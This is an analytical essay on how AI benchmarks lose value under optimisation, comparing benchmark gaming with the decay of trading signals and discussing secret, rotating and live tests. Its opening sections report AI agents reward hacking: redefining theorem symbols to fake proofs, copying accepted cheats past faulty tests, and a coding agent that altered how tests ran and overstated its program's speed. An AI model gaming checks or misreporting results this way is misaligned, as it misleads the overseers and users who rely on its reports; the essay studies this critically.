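Cheating does spread between AI agents that can read one another's work. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical problems and shared a library of accepted proofs. An agent called prover-theta discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproven statement trivially true without changing its text. Other agents found the false proofs while searching the library for good techniques. According to tbreak, the agents had honestly solved 37 problems before this, and the trick helped them clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, for instance by checking the fake proofs or warning others, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

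Acceptance by the proof checker was a good signal for the first 37 problems and a bad one afterwards. The crowd sped up this change but wasn't essential to it. The trick could make almost any theorem trivial, so prover-theta might have cleared the rest of the list alone.

It is also hard to tell from such incidents how much the agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board and points out that an agent would probably have found the board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat.

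*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gets around this by controlling what each agent sees. In its 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents worked on problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with one faulty test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled to show whether the system had accepted it.

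Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. When one added sentence told single agents this, 30 of 68 cheated, even though they had no teammates to copy. Of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, four cheated.

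Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. Vaid had an AI reviewer check the code, and it let through only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated. They may have taken the record as permission, or just learned from it a method that worked. Warnings from honest teammates helped much more if they arrived before the system had accepted anything. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record was unlabelled, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

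In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Only the planted cheater's neighbours were assigned at random, so that gap may overstate how much agents influenced each other. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

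The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid notes that another team found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

#### Why a team of agents isn't a market of developers

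About four fifths of Vaid's agents were copies of one model, gpt-5.6-luna. They worked on the same problem, could read one another's code and had nothing to gain from a teammate's failure. Rival developers keep their code and training methods private, and each wants to outperform the others.

The cheating also spread through text that the agents read, without any change to the models. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, and the difference had largely disappeared. By contrast, a flaw that a developer trains into a model stays in every conversation until somebody trains it out.

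People at a company could still behave a little like Vaid's agents. If a leaderboard accepts a rival's trick and customers reward it, the company has both a method to copy and a sign that nobody will object. Testing this would require data on what developers do after they learn of a rival's exploit, and a signal that was informative to begin with. Vaid's experiments had no such signal, because every correct solution failed the faulty test, so a pass never indicated a correct solution, even with only one agent.

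## Private, rotating and randomised tests

Funds keep a profitable signal secret because, as McLean and Pontiff found, others trade on it once it is public. An evaluator, who runs a benchmark and publishes the scores, can also hide its questions, replace them regularly or draw them at random. But its secret is harder to keep than a fund's, because it has to give the test to the developers it is hiding the questions from, and they learn something about the next test from each one.

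### A test that developers can't predict

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, describe this as a game between one evaluator and one developer. Many tasks matter to society, some more than others. The evaluator wants a model that is good at all of them but knows only some of them. The developer only wants a high score, and may know of tasks the evaluator doesn't, because developers have large private test collections. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and compute the score. The developer then trains whichever model it expects to score highest, and the evaluator runs the test.

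If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, ability at anything else has no effect on the score, so a developer won't give up even a little performance on a listed task to get much better at an unlisted one. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any fixed list that leaves something out, there are circumstances in which the best model for the developer is worse for society than another it could have trained. This is a worst-case result, and a published test may do little harm if practice on the listed tasks also improves performance on the unlisted ones.

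If the evaluator keeps its task list secret and scores the model on one task drawn at random from it, the developer has to prepare for every task it thinks might be on the list, especially the most likely ones. For example, suppose half of a model's users write in English and half in Hindi, and the model's score in each language is the square root of the share of training effort spent on that language. The evaluator has only English tasks, but the developer doesn't know that.

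| Developer's estimate of the chance of an English task | Effort spent on English | English score | Hindi score | Average for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 90% | 99% | 99 | 11 | 55 |
| 70% | 84% | 92 | 39 | 66 |
| 50% | 50% | 71 | 71 | 71 |

In the last row, the test contains no Hindi, but the developer still spends half its effort on Hindi. This benefit comes entirely from the developer's mistaken belief about the test. Drawing a task at random from a *public* list would achieve nothing here, since the developer would train for the list. Secrecy also gives the developer no reason to train for a task that neither side has thought of.

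Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most

4B × D

where B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task. D measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the tasks' real importance, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. A well-informed developer that assumes the evaluator is equally well informed will train for what society needs. If it is sure that the test is all in English, secrecy gains nothing.

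### How the secret leaks

Evaluators usually run a test many times. In the repeated version of the game, the developer sees which tasks the evaluator used in each round and updates its beliefs. Truong and colleagues assume that it knows about all F tasks and starts with an accurate view of their importance. After it has observed m tasks, it gives a weight of m/(m + F) to what it has seen and the rest to its original view. The loss is then at most

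4B m / (m + F)

The table works this out for 1,000 tasks, with 10 drawn in each round.

| Round | Tasks observed | Weight on what the developer has seen | Upper limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 4% of B |
| 10 | 100 | 9% | 36% of B |
| 20 | 200 | 17% | 67% of B |
| 33 | 330 | 25% | 99% of B |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50% | 200% of B |

The loss can never exceed B, so the formula is informative only up to about 333 observed tasks, or 33 rounds, which is less than eight months for a weekly leaderboard. After that, the true loss could be large or small. A tighter version of the same proof replaces the 4 with a 2, which makes the formula informative for up to 1,000 observed tasks, or 100 rounds.

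Like the half-life of alpha, this gives a rough time scale for decay, but the decay happens even with one developer, so it isn't caused by crowding. More developers would speed it up if the evaluator drew different tasks for each of them and they could all see each other's tasks.

An evaluator can slow the leak by using fewer tasks, but this makes the scores noisier. If a model's results vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over 10 random tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. With 100 tasks the standard error falls to 2 points, but the developer has seen more than 333 tasks by the end of the fourth round.

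#### New kinds of task

Fresh questions of the same kinds don't solve this problem, because the developer is learning which kinds of task the evaluator uses. The Ladder leaderboard doesn't solve it either, because it was designed for a different leak, in which scores reveal the answers to a fixed set of questions. Truong and colleagues propose continually adding kinds of task that the test has missed. For instance, if users complain about a model's Hindi, the evaluator adds Hindi tasks.

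In their model, the evaluator moves a share ρ of the test's weight to a newly found gap in each round. The developer's old observations go out of date at the same rate, so it never has more than k/ρ useful ones, where k is the number of tasks per round. With 10 tasks a round and a ρ of 10%, that is 100 observations, and the upper limit on the loss stays at its round 10 level in the table. The test also gets closer to what society needs, so a developer that predicts the test correctly does less harm.

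Truong and colleagues tried this in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. From 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions, they estimated eight underlying skills and built a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew only 90 of the tasks, which used four of the skills. The simulated developer had limited capacity to divide among all eight skills.

In a single round with a random, secret task, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible result for society. It did worse with a published test, however many of the 90 tasks the evaluator published. Over 200 rounds without new kinds of task, the loss kept growing, and faster with more tasks per round. When the evaluator corrected 10% or 20% of the test each round, the loss rose at first and then fell.

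The losses were small compared with the models' value to society in the single-round version, which was between 0.25 and 0.55. The graph of the loss per round goes up to only 0.006, and the highest totals over 200 rounds average about 0.04 per round. The theoretical limit is therefore a poor guide to the size of the loss. A rule of thumb for the best number of tasks per round was also inaccurate, giving about 10 when the best number was 3 and about 12 when it was 34, though in the second case many other numbers did almost as well.

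The simulation uses real exam data, but the developer's behaviour in it is an assumption, so it can't show whether real developers train more broadly when they don't know what a test contains.

### An agent that learned of a hidden test

A small experiment suggests that the idea can work. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Dan Luu (2026) describes having a coding agent spend a month writing a program that searches text for patterns. He told it to beat an established program on a public set of speed tests without tailoring the new program to them. The agent reported that its program was 1.4 times as fast as the established one. On a different set of tests, it was 10 times slower, and some searches took so long that Luu gave up waiting.

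Luu then told the agent he would also judge it on a hidden set of tests. After more work, its program was only about 2.4 times slower on the hidden set, or four times slower on the tests Luu thought mattered most. He says mentioning a hidden test worked better than telling the agent not to cheat.

Luu later discovered that the agent had changed how the public tests ran. Under the proper rules, its program was 1.5 times *slower* than the established one even on the public tests. The remaining gap between public and hidden tests was smaller than he had thought, which makes the trick look more effective. But he kept finding more cheating, including a search that returned its answer without reading the text. He also tried the trick on only one project, didn't give a second agent the same extra time without the warning, and doesn't know whether the result generalises.

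### Rotation and secrecy in practice

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test that changes its questions regularly. It takes many of them from recent mathematics contests, news articles and datasets, so that older models can't have seen the answers. Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of the questions, and the new ones stay private for a month. Every question has an objectively correct answer, so scoring doesn't need a human or AI judge.

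Model rankings hardly changed in the first two updates, with rank correlations above 0.997. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because most of the questions hadn't changed either (the second update replaced only 132 of 1,000).

As with GSM1k, new questions don't stop a developer from practising for the type of question. White and colleagues do add new types and harder versions to LiveBench. They started with 18 tasks in six categories, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, counted 21 tasks in seven categories. In Truong and colleagues' terms, LiveBench replaces its questions quickly but seems to expand its coverage slowly.

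*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of very hard academic questions, has a refined version called HLE-Diamond. It has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. Refining a test can remove bad questions but can't make published ones secret again. Artificial Analysis changes which tests count towards its overall index. Six of the nine tests in version 5.0.1 are revised versions of earlier ones, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. These changes keep the index useful for comparing new models but make it harder to compare scores from different years.

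#### Who can see a private test?

A private test is rarely hidden from everyone. The blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) points out that to test a closed model, the evaluator has to send the questions to the company that owns it. The company can promise not to keep them, but outsiders can't easily check whether it has kept that promise.

Sometimes a developer owns the test used to evaluate its models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 18 models, including Google's, on 544 questions that are easy for people but still difficult for leading models. The team is from Google, and only about 20% of the questions are public. There is no sign that Google trained on the private questions, but unlike its rivals, it could.

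Outside companies also write private tests. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, has 132 private coding tasks from Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, and Artificial Analysis runs its own version. Having a second organisation run a test makes it harder for the author to misreport scores, but the author still chooses the tasks.

#### When the private test measures something else

Keeping a test private can also change how closely its scores match customer satisfaction. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. They compared a model's score on each benchmark with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs were closest to what that benchmark tested. When language models played the developers, switching from public to private tests narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on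 10 benchmarks and widened it on three.

The gap widened because the private versions weighted skills a little differently. For example, on a medical benchmark that is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, a model with 50 points for knowledge and 80 for reasoning scores 60.5. If the private version is half knowledge and half reasoning, the same model scores 65 without being any more useful to a doctor.

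Dave and colleagues chose these weights themselves, so the count of 10 and three is weak evidence about real benchmarks. In runs where the developers followed simple rules, the new weights accounted for at least 93% of the change, and secrecy had almost no effect on the developers' skills. But those developers couldn't tell which tests were private, so this result isn't evidence against Truong and colleagues' theory.

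### Live trading contests

The answers to a test about next week's share prices can't leak, because they don't exist yet. In a test on old prices, like AlphaAgent's, a model may have read what happened next, so several organisations let AI models trade in live markets instead.

In the first season of Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, six models each started with $10,000 and traded cryptocurrencies. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances from November 2025.

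| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

A week before the end of the contest, the two leading models had more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* simulated a trader that bought and sold at random with similar borrowing, and about 10% of the runs did as well as the best model. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one does that well is about 47%.

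Later contests were just as hard to interpret. A Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes four two-week rounds in which eight models traded US technology stocks. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the money overall. One model made 158 trades and another made 1,418 under the same instructions.

Two weeks is too short to measure trading skill. A trader's average return is distinguishable from chance, at two standard errors, only if the annual Sharpe ratio is above 2 divided by the square root of the number of years, which is about 10 for two weeks. In Khandani and Lo's simulation, the contrarian strategy had a ratio that high in 1998, before trading costs, but not in 2007. A trader with a ratio of 1, which would be good for a real fund, would need four years, and by then developers would have replaced the model many times.

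Longer contests help a little. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) set up one that runs continuously in several markets. Another approach is to ask for many separate forecasts, which reduces the role of chance. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha has AI models predict the direction of companies' earnings estimates, and ThinkAdvisor reports that ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in late 2025. That result is hard to judge without knowing how often a simple rule, such as always guessing "up", would have been right.

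A public contest may also miss the best AI traders. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects that when AI strategies start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while", because trading on them makes more money than publicising them.

### What secrecy costs

Secret questions make mistakes harder to find. An outside programmer and OpenAI could both audit SWE-bench Pro because 731 of its problems were public. If the whole benchmark had been private, buyers might still be relying on problems whose tests reject correct solutions. LiveBench publishes its questions after a month, which is a reasonable compromise because outsiders can check old scores while the newest questions stay hidden.

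Buyers also have to trust the evaluator more when they can't see the test. Esposito and Zhang argue that the market produces too few independent benchmarks and too many that make their makers look good. In their model, there is more to gain from influencing a benchmark when more depends on its scores. Secrecy makes such influence harder to detect, so a private test needs an evaluator with less to gain from the result.

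New questions also cost money. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam and competed for $500,000 in prizes, according to Epoch AI. That is $200 a question, before the cost of review. At that rate, replacing a sixth of them every month, as LiveBench does with its own questions, would cost about $1 million a year in prizes alone.

LiveBench can keep updating its questions partly because software generates many of them, for instance by adding spelling mistakes to the summaries of new papers. This method adds questions to existing kinds of task, but new kinds take more work to add. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large benchmark collection run by Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere were producing hundreds a year.

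## How optimising a benchmark differs from trading on a price signal

A trader who buys a share raises its price for everyone else following the same signal, whereas a developer that trains for a benchmark changes only its own model. Most other differences between the two cases follow from this.

| | Trading on a price signal | Optimising a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Each trade moves the price for everyone | Training leaves rivals' scores alone but can lower their rank |
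| Who loses | Traders, who earn less | Readers of the scores, who learn less |
| Feedback | Profits shrink | The score can keep rising |
| Limit | The edge no longer covers costs | The score reaches its ceiling, or readers lose interest |
| Recovery | The edge grows again when money leaves | Leaked answers stay leaked |
| By-product | More accurate prices | Sometimes a more capable model |

### Competition for rank

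If one developer raises its score on a fixed benchmark from 70% to 80%, a rival that scored 75% still has 75%. The rival loses its place in the ranking, and perhaps some sales. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption. The correlation alone doesn't prove that buyers follow leaderboards, since better models would rank higher and sell more even if buyers ignored leaderboards.

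On a site like Arena, where models compete head to head, even the win rate depends on the opponents. Raman and colleagues model this as a contest in which developers divide their investment among several capabilities. A simpler contest is enough to show what happens to profits. Suppose that N equally good developers compete for sales worth $100 million, and that each one's chance of winning them equals its share of all the money spent on training for the benchmark. Each developer then does best by spending

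100 (N − 1) / N² million dollars

and can expect a profit of 100 / N² million. With two developers, each spends $25 million and expects to keep $25 million. With ten, each spends $9 million and expects to keep $1 million.

Profits in the N-trader calculation shrink in much the same way, in proportion to 1 / (N + 1)², so the analogy works well for the competitors. It works less well for the signal, because all ten developers spend the same amount and gain about the same number of points, which leaves the ranking as good as before. Each developer also spends less than it would with only one rival, so scores are less inflated with ten developers than with two, unless the prize has grown too.

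### Who loses, and how they find out

Traders earn less when a signal they use decays, so they have a reason to notice. A decayed benchmark harms the people who rely on its scores, such as a hospital choosing a model for its staff, while the developer with the misleading score may gain customers. Developers do lose something if they also use the benchmark to choose their training data, because they then move towards worse models.

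How quickly a trader notices decay depends on the strategy, and a slow strategy can decay for years before anyone can be sure. If the contrarian strategy's average return had suddenly dropped to zero in 1998, a trader could have detected it at two standard errors in about nine trading days. In 2007, when the return was smaller, it would have taken about half a year.

A benchmark has no daily account of this kind. Somebody has to set out to check whether it still works, and few people do. By 2023, scores on RealToxicityPrompts, which tests how readily a model produces offensive text, no longer distinguished several versions of GPT, but the benchmark remained in wide use beyond 2024, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) calls the relationship between academic benchmark scores and practical usefulness "relatively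 unmapped". *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined whether, among 56 benchmarks, those said to measure similar things agree. The data collection included about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end AI chips, but the results cover only one point in time, so they can't show decay.

#### Self-improvement without outside feedback

Feedback would matter even more if AI systems took over AI research and improved themselves inside a data centre. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that they would run short of real-world signals. Models become good at what they practise, he says, but for most jobs AI companies have only text *about* the work. There is plenty of advice on how to negotiate but hardly any record of the steps that made a negotiation succeed. A more efficient learning method doesn't help if there are no relevant data to learn from.

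Reed doesn't think simulations would fill the gap. Automated researchers couldn't mark attempts at a task they don't yet understand, and some of the necessary facts don't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until it is on sale. Reed therefore expects an isolated system to keep raising its benchmark scores without getting much better at most work outside coding, and cites as evidence METR's study of code that passes SWE-bench's tests but that maintainers would reject.

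*State of play of AI progress*, a post on the newsletter Interconnects, argued that language models show no sign of following AlphaGo, the Go program that became far stronger than any human by practising one narrow skill. A reader who disagreed commented that developers could reward a model for research ideas that improve performance, at least in small experiments, and could train it to forecast the results of training runs. The reader thinks these skills might carry over to tasks that are harder to check. If they don't, models that are very capable researchers could still work out how to handle real-world jobs, even if people would have taken much longer.

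The two sides disagree mainly about how far skills transfer. Reed's argument is weakest for AI research, because developers can test in a data centre whether a new method trains a model faster. It is stronger for jobs whose results depend on other people's choices. The problem he describes is nearly the opposite of crowding, because the signal fails when the developer has too little contact with outsiders, and more users would improve it.

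### What makes people stop

Funds stop trading on a signal when the remaining edge no longer covers their costs, and each new competitor makes that happen sooner. A developer will keep training for a benchmark as long as another point brings in more sales than it costs. Competition doesn't reliably reduce the value of that extra point and may increase it. For example, a four-point gain lets a developer catch up with two rivals if models are two points apart, but with eight if they are half a point apart.

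A good score can cost little compared with what it is worth to a developer. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) mentions reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Combining many tasks in one benchmark makes cheating harder. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats each task as a voter and each model as a candidate, and counts how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put its model first. In the worst case, no efficient method finds the smallest set of tasks that would work. This gives limited protection, because a rich developer can train on all of them.

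In practice, developers put less effort into a benchmark as scores approach 100% and readers lose interest. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) compares benchmarks widely regarded as saturated with ones still in active use, and finds that the saturated group appears less often in leading developers' recent reports. The comparison is partly circular, because one reason for classing a benchmark as saturated was that a stronger one had replaced it. Even if the effect is real, developers may keep using a benchmark well after its scores have stopped distinguishing the best models, whereas a trader leaves when the profit has gone.

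### Whether the signal comes back

If five of nine traders give up, the edge in the N-trader example rises from 10 cents to 20. It recovers because it depends on how much money traders put into the strategy, not on how many people know it.

A benchmark doesn't recover when developers lose interest in it, because the answers are still on the web and in the models that memorised them. A developer can filter the answers out of the next model's training data, but buyers then have to trust that the filtering was thorough. A benchmark can still rank weaker models after the best ones score near its maximum.

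Scores on some benchmarks do start rising again after a plateau, but for a different reason. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) studied the history of 3,765 image and language benchmarks. They point out that the best score can stop rising because the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest or the score has reached its ceiling. They sorted 1,079 score histories into three shapes, and 241 looked like a long flat stretch followed by a jump. In those cases a technical breakthrough probably raised the score, and it would have done so however many people were using the benchmark.

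The usual remedy is a new benchmark. GPQA, a graduate-level science test, lasted about two years, which Epoch AI's Burnham considers impressive. Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of replacements to rise steeply, since questions hard enough for the best models require increasingly scarce experts. They also expect benchmark makers to spend too little, because others get most of the benefit. If a benchmark's value grows with the square root of what its maker spends, a maker that captures a fifth of the value will spend a twenty-fifth of what would be best for society.

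### When a worn-out signal is good news

When traders use up a signal, prices become more accurate. Training for a benchmark can have a similar by-product if it gives the model a skill people want. Burnham says that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem", even if models reach 100% on the day it comes out, because readers then know that models can do those tasks.

In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation. It can run the original but can't see its code. Adamczewski, who led the work, meant the tasks to be very hard, but models had solved many of them before the benchmark came out. One was a text-formatting tool with about 16,000 lines of code in the original, which he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks to rebuild without AI. Developers couldn't have trained for an unreleased benchmark, although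 the code of some original programs is public and a model may remember parts of it.

Trading on a signal makes the price more accurate, which helps everyone who uses it, whatever the trader intended. Optimising a benchmark is less dependably useful to others, because the skills a model practises help only if they carry over from the test to real work. A score of 97% looks the same whether or not they do, so readers need results on new tasks to tell.

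### The best case for the analogy

The analogy is strongest if each user of a benchmark makes it slightly less useful for everyone, as each boat depletes a shared fishing ground. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, shows how several actors can together cause a failure that none of them would cause alone. In his model of group overoptimisation, raising a metric is helpful up to a threshold and harmful beyond it, and the actors can push the metric past that threshold only together.

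A second version makes clear why nobody notices. Each actor sees and raises only its own metric, x, while the goal depends on the total S of everyone's x:

goal = b + S if S is at most T

goal = b − S if S is above T

where T is the threshold and b is a constant. In the table, every actor raises its metric to 3, the threshold is 10 and b is 20.

| Actors | Each actor's own metric | Total | Goal |
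|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 23 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 26 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 29 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 8 |

The fourth actor does exactly what the first did, and all four metrics look fine after the goal has collapsed. Manheim's example is overfishing in several regions, where each group sees only its local fish while the whole population approaches collapse. Similarly, in August 2007 a fund's borrowing might have been safe if no other fund had held the same shares.

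The model applies only if something adds up across the actors. Published answers might, but training effort doesn't, because the effort one developer puts into its model adds nothing to another's. Suppose a model memorises an answer only if its training data contain more than ten copies, and four developers each post three copies of their solution online. No developer's copies are enough alone, but the next web crawl collects all twelve, so every model trained on it memorises the answer.

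Esposito and Zhang's model can show how much damage this could do. In their model, a question's power to separate the best models is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal. The exposure z runs from 0 for a question that nobody could have prepared for to 1 for one that everybody has seen.

Esposito and Zhang don't say how z depends on the number of developers. Suppose each developer's use of the benchmark has a 5% chance of making a given answer public, independently of the others. With N developers, the share of questions still unexposed is then 0.95 to the power N, or 60% with ten developers and 21% with thirty. In the opening worked example, with all the error counted as noise, the correlation between score and ability would drop from 0.89 to 0.77 with ten developers and to 0.39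 with thirty. This would be crowding in the full sense, because one developer's use would make everyone's scores less informative. But the 5% is invented, and most answers on SWE-bench Verified were public before the benchmark existed.

#### Four links between developers

Developers can affect each other's scores through public data and through shared suppliers of training exercises. These suppliers can spread a flaw but don't make it worse. Reed describes one such supplier, Mechanize, which says an engineer there spends a week building an exercise to correct a single failure in a leading model.

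Developers also copy each other's methods, but the harm may be temporary, because the ranking recovers once they all gain equally from a trick.

The fourth link is market pressure. When buyers all choose by the same ranking, they raise the stakes of ranking well, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. Market pressure and public data are the links most like crowding. But market pressure depends on the number of buyers, so two developers competing for a huge market could face more of it than twenty competing for a small one.

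### Studies of many benchmarks

If popularity wears benchmarks out, it should show up in a comparison of many of them. The largest recent attempt is by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who studied 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. They measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

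saturation = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

The result is close to 1 when the top five are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are far apart. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age wasn't statistically significant. More cited benchmarks were also more saturated, largely because they were older. After accounting for age, saturation had a correlation of 0.22 with citations (p = 0.12) and 0.05 with how often developers' reports mention the benchmark (p = 0.73). Akhtar and colleagues conclude that age and the size of the test explain saturation better than popularity does.

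This is weak evidence against crowding. With about 60 benchmarks, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 0.5. The study also included benchmarks from developers' reports only if they appeared in at least five reports, so it mostly compares popular benchmarks with very popular ones. It found no difference between public and private tests either, but only four of the 60 were private.

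The formula also calculates the standard error in an unusual way. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root. For a 500-question test on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 91%, this gives a saturation of 0.76, which they class as high. The ordinary standard error would give 0.002, which they class as very low. The choice hardly changes the order of the benchmarks (the rank correlation is 0.92), so the comparison with popularity may still hold. But the finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on it.

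A more basic problem is that saturation doesn't measure lost predictive value. The top five models may be tied because they are equally good, and a benchmark that clearly separates models may be ranking them by how well they memorised it.

#### Benchmarks that developers report and ones they don't

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes closer to a direct test by looking for exploited benchmarks. It counts a benchmark as one that developers optimise for if any of eight leading AI companies has published a score on it. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks than on the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. It equals about two and a half months of progress at the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year.

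If training for a benchmark helped every model equally, the method would miss the resulting inflation almost completely. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same scores, so the benchmark would look easier. An average difference in capability also doesn't show whether either group of benchmarks ranks models correctly.

The same paper has a measure better suited to the question, which is how well benchmark scores predict METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. The combined capability estimate explained 85% of the variation between models, and the typical single benchmark explained 62%. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench did worse than guessing the average. LiveBench changes its questions regularly, so its poor result casts some doubt on popularity as the explanation for SWE-bench Verified's. But only 18 of the 38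 benchmarks had at least five models in common with METR's data, and some of those had only five, so none of the individual results is reliable.

### How to tell crowding from other causes

A better study would track how well each benchmark predicts an independent result, such as the time horizon or performance on real work.

| Comparison | If many users wear a benchmark out | If each developer's own training distorts its scores | If models outgrow it |
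|---|---|---|---|
| Many developers or few, at equal age and difficulty | Predictive value falls faster with many | The number matters only if it changes how hard or how unevenly they train | No difference |
| Neglected benchmarks | Keep their predictive value | Keep their predictive value | Lose it as models near the ceiling |
| Models from developers that ignore the benchmark | Their scores become less accurate too | Their scores stay accurate | Their scores bunch together near the ceiling |

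Neglected benchmarks would show whether use matters, but they can't distinguish the effect of many users from that of one heavy user, as the last row can. Traders lose their edge when other funds trade on the same signal, even if they have never heard of those funds, but a developer that has never trained for a benchmark should get an accurate score however hard its rivals train, unless the answers have reached it through public data.

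The neglected benchmarks also have the fewest results. In Ott and colleagues' collection, only 51% of benchmarks had scores from three or more dates. Researchers could fill some of the gaps by running old and new downloadable models on neglected benchmarks. If the true correlation between the number of developers and the loss of predictive value were 0.3, they would need about 85 benchmarks to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

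The owner of a new benchmark could learn more by randomly dividing its questions into two sets and giving one set to two developers and the other to twenty. After a year, the owner would test models from developers that had received neither set and check which set ranked them better. If both sets did equally well, the extra users would have harmed only themselves and the people who read their scores.
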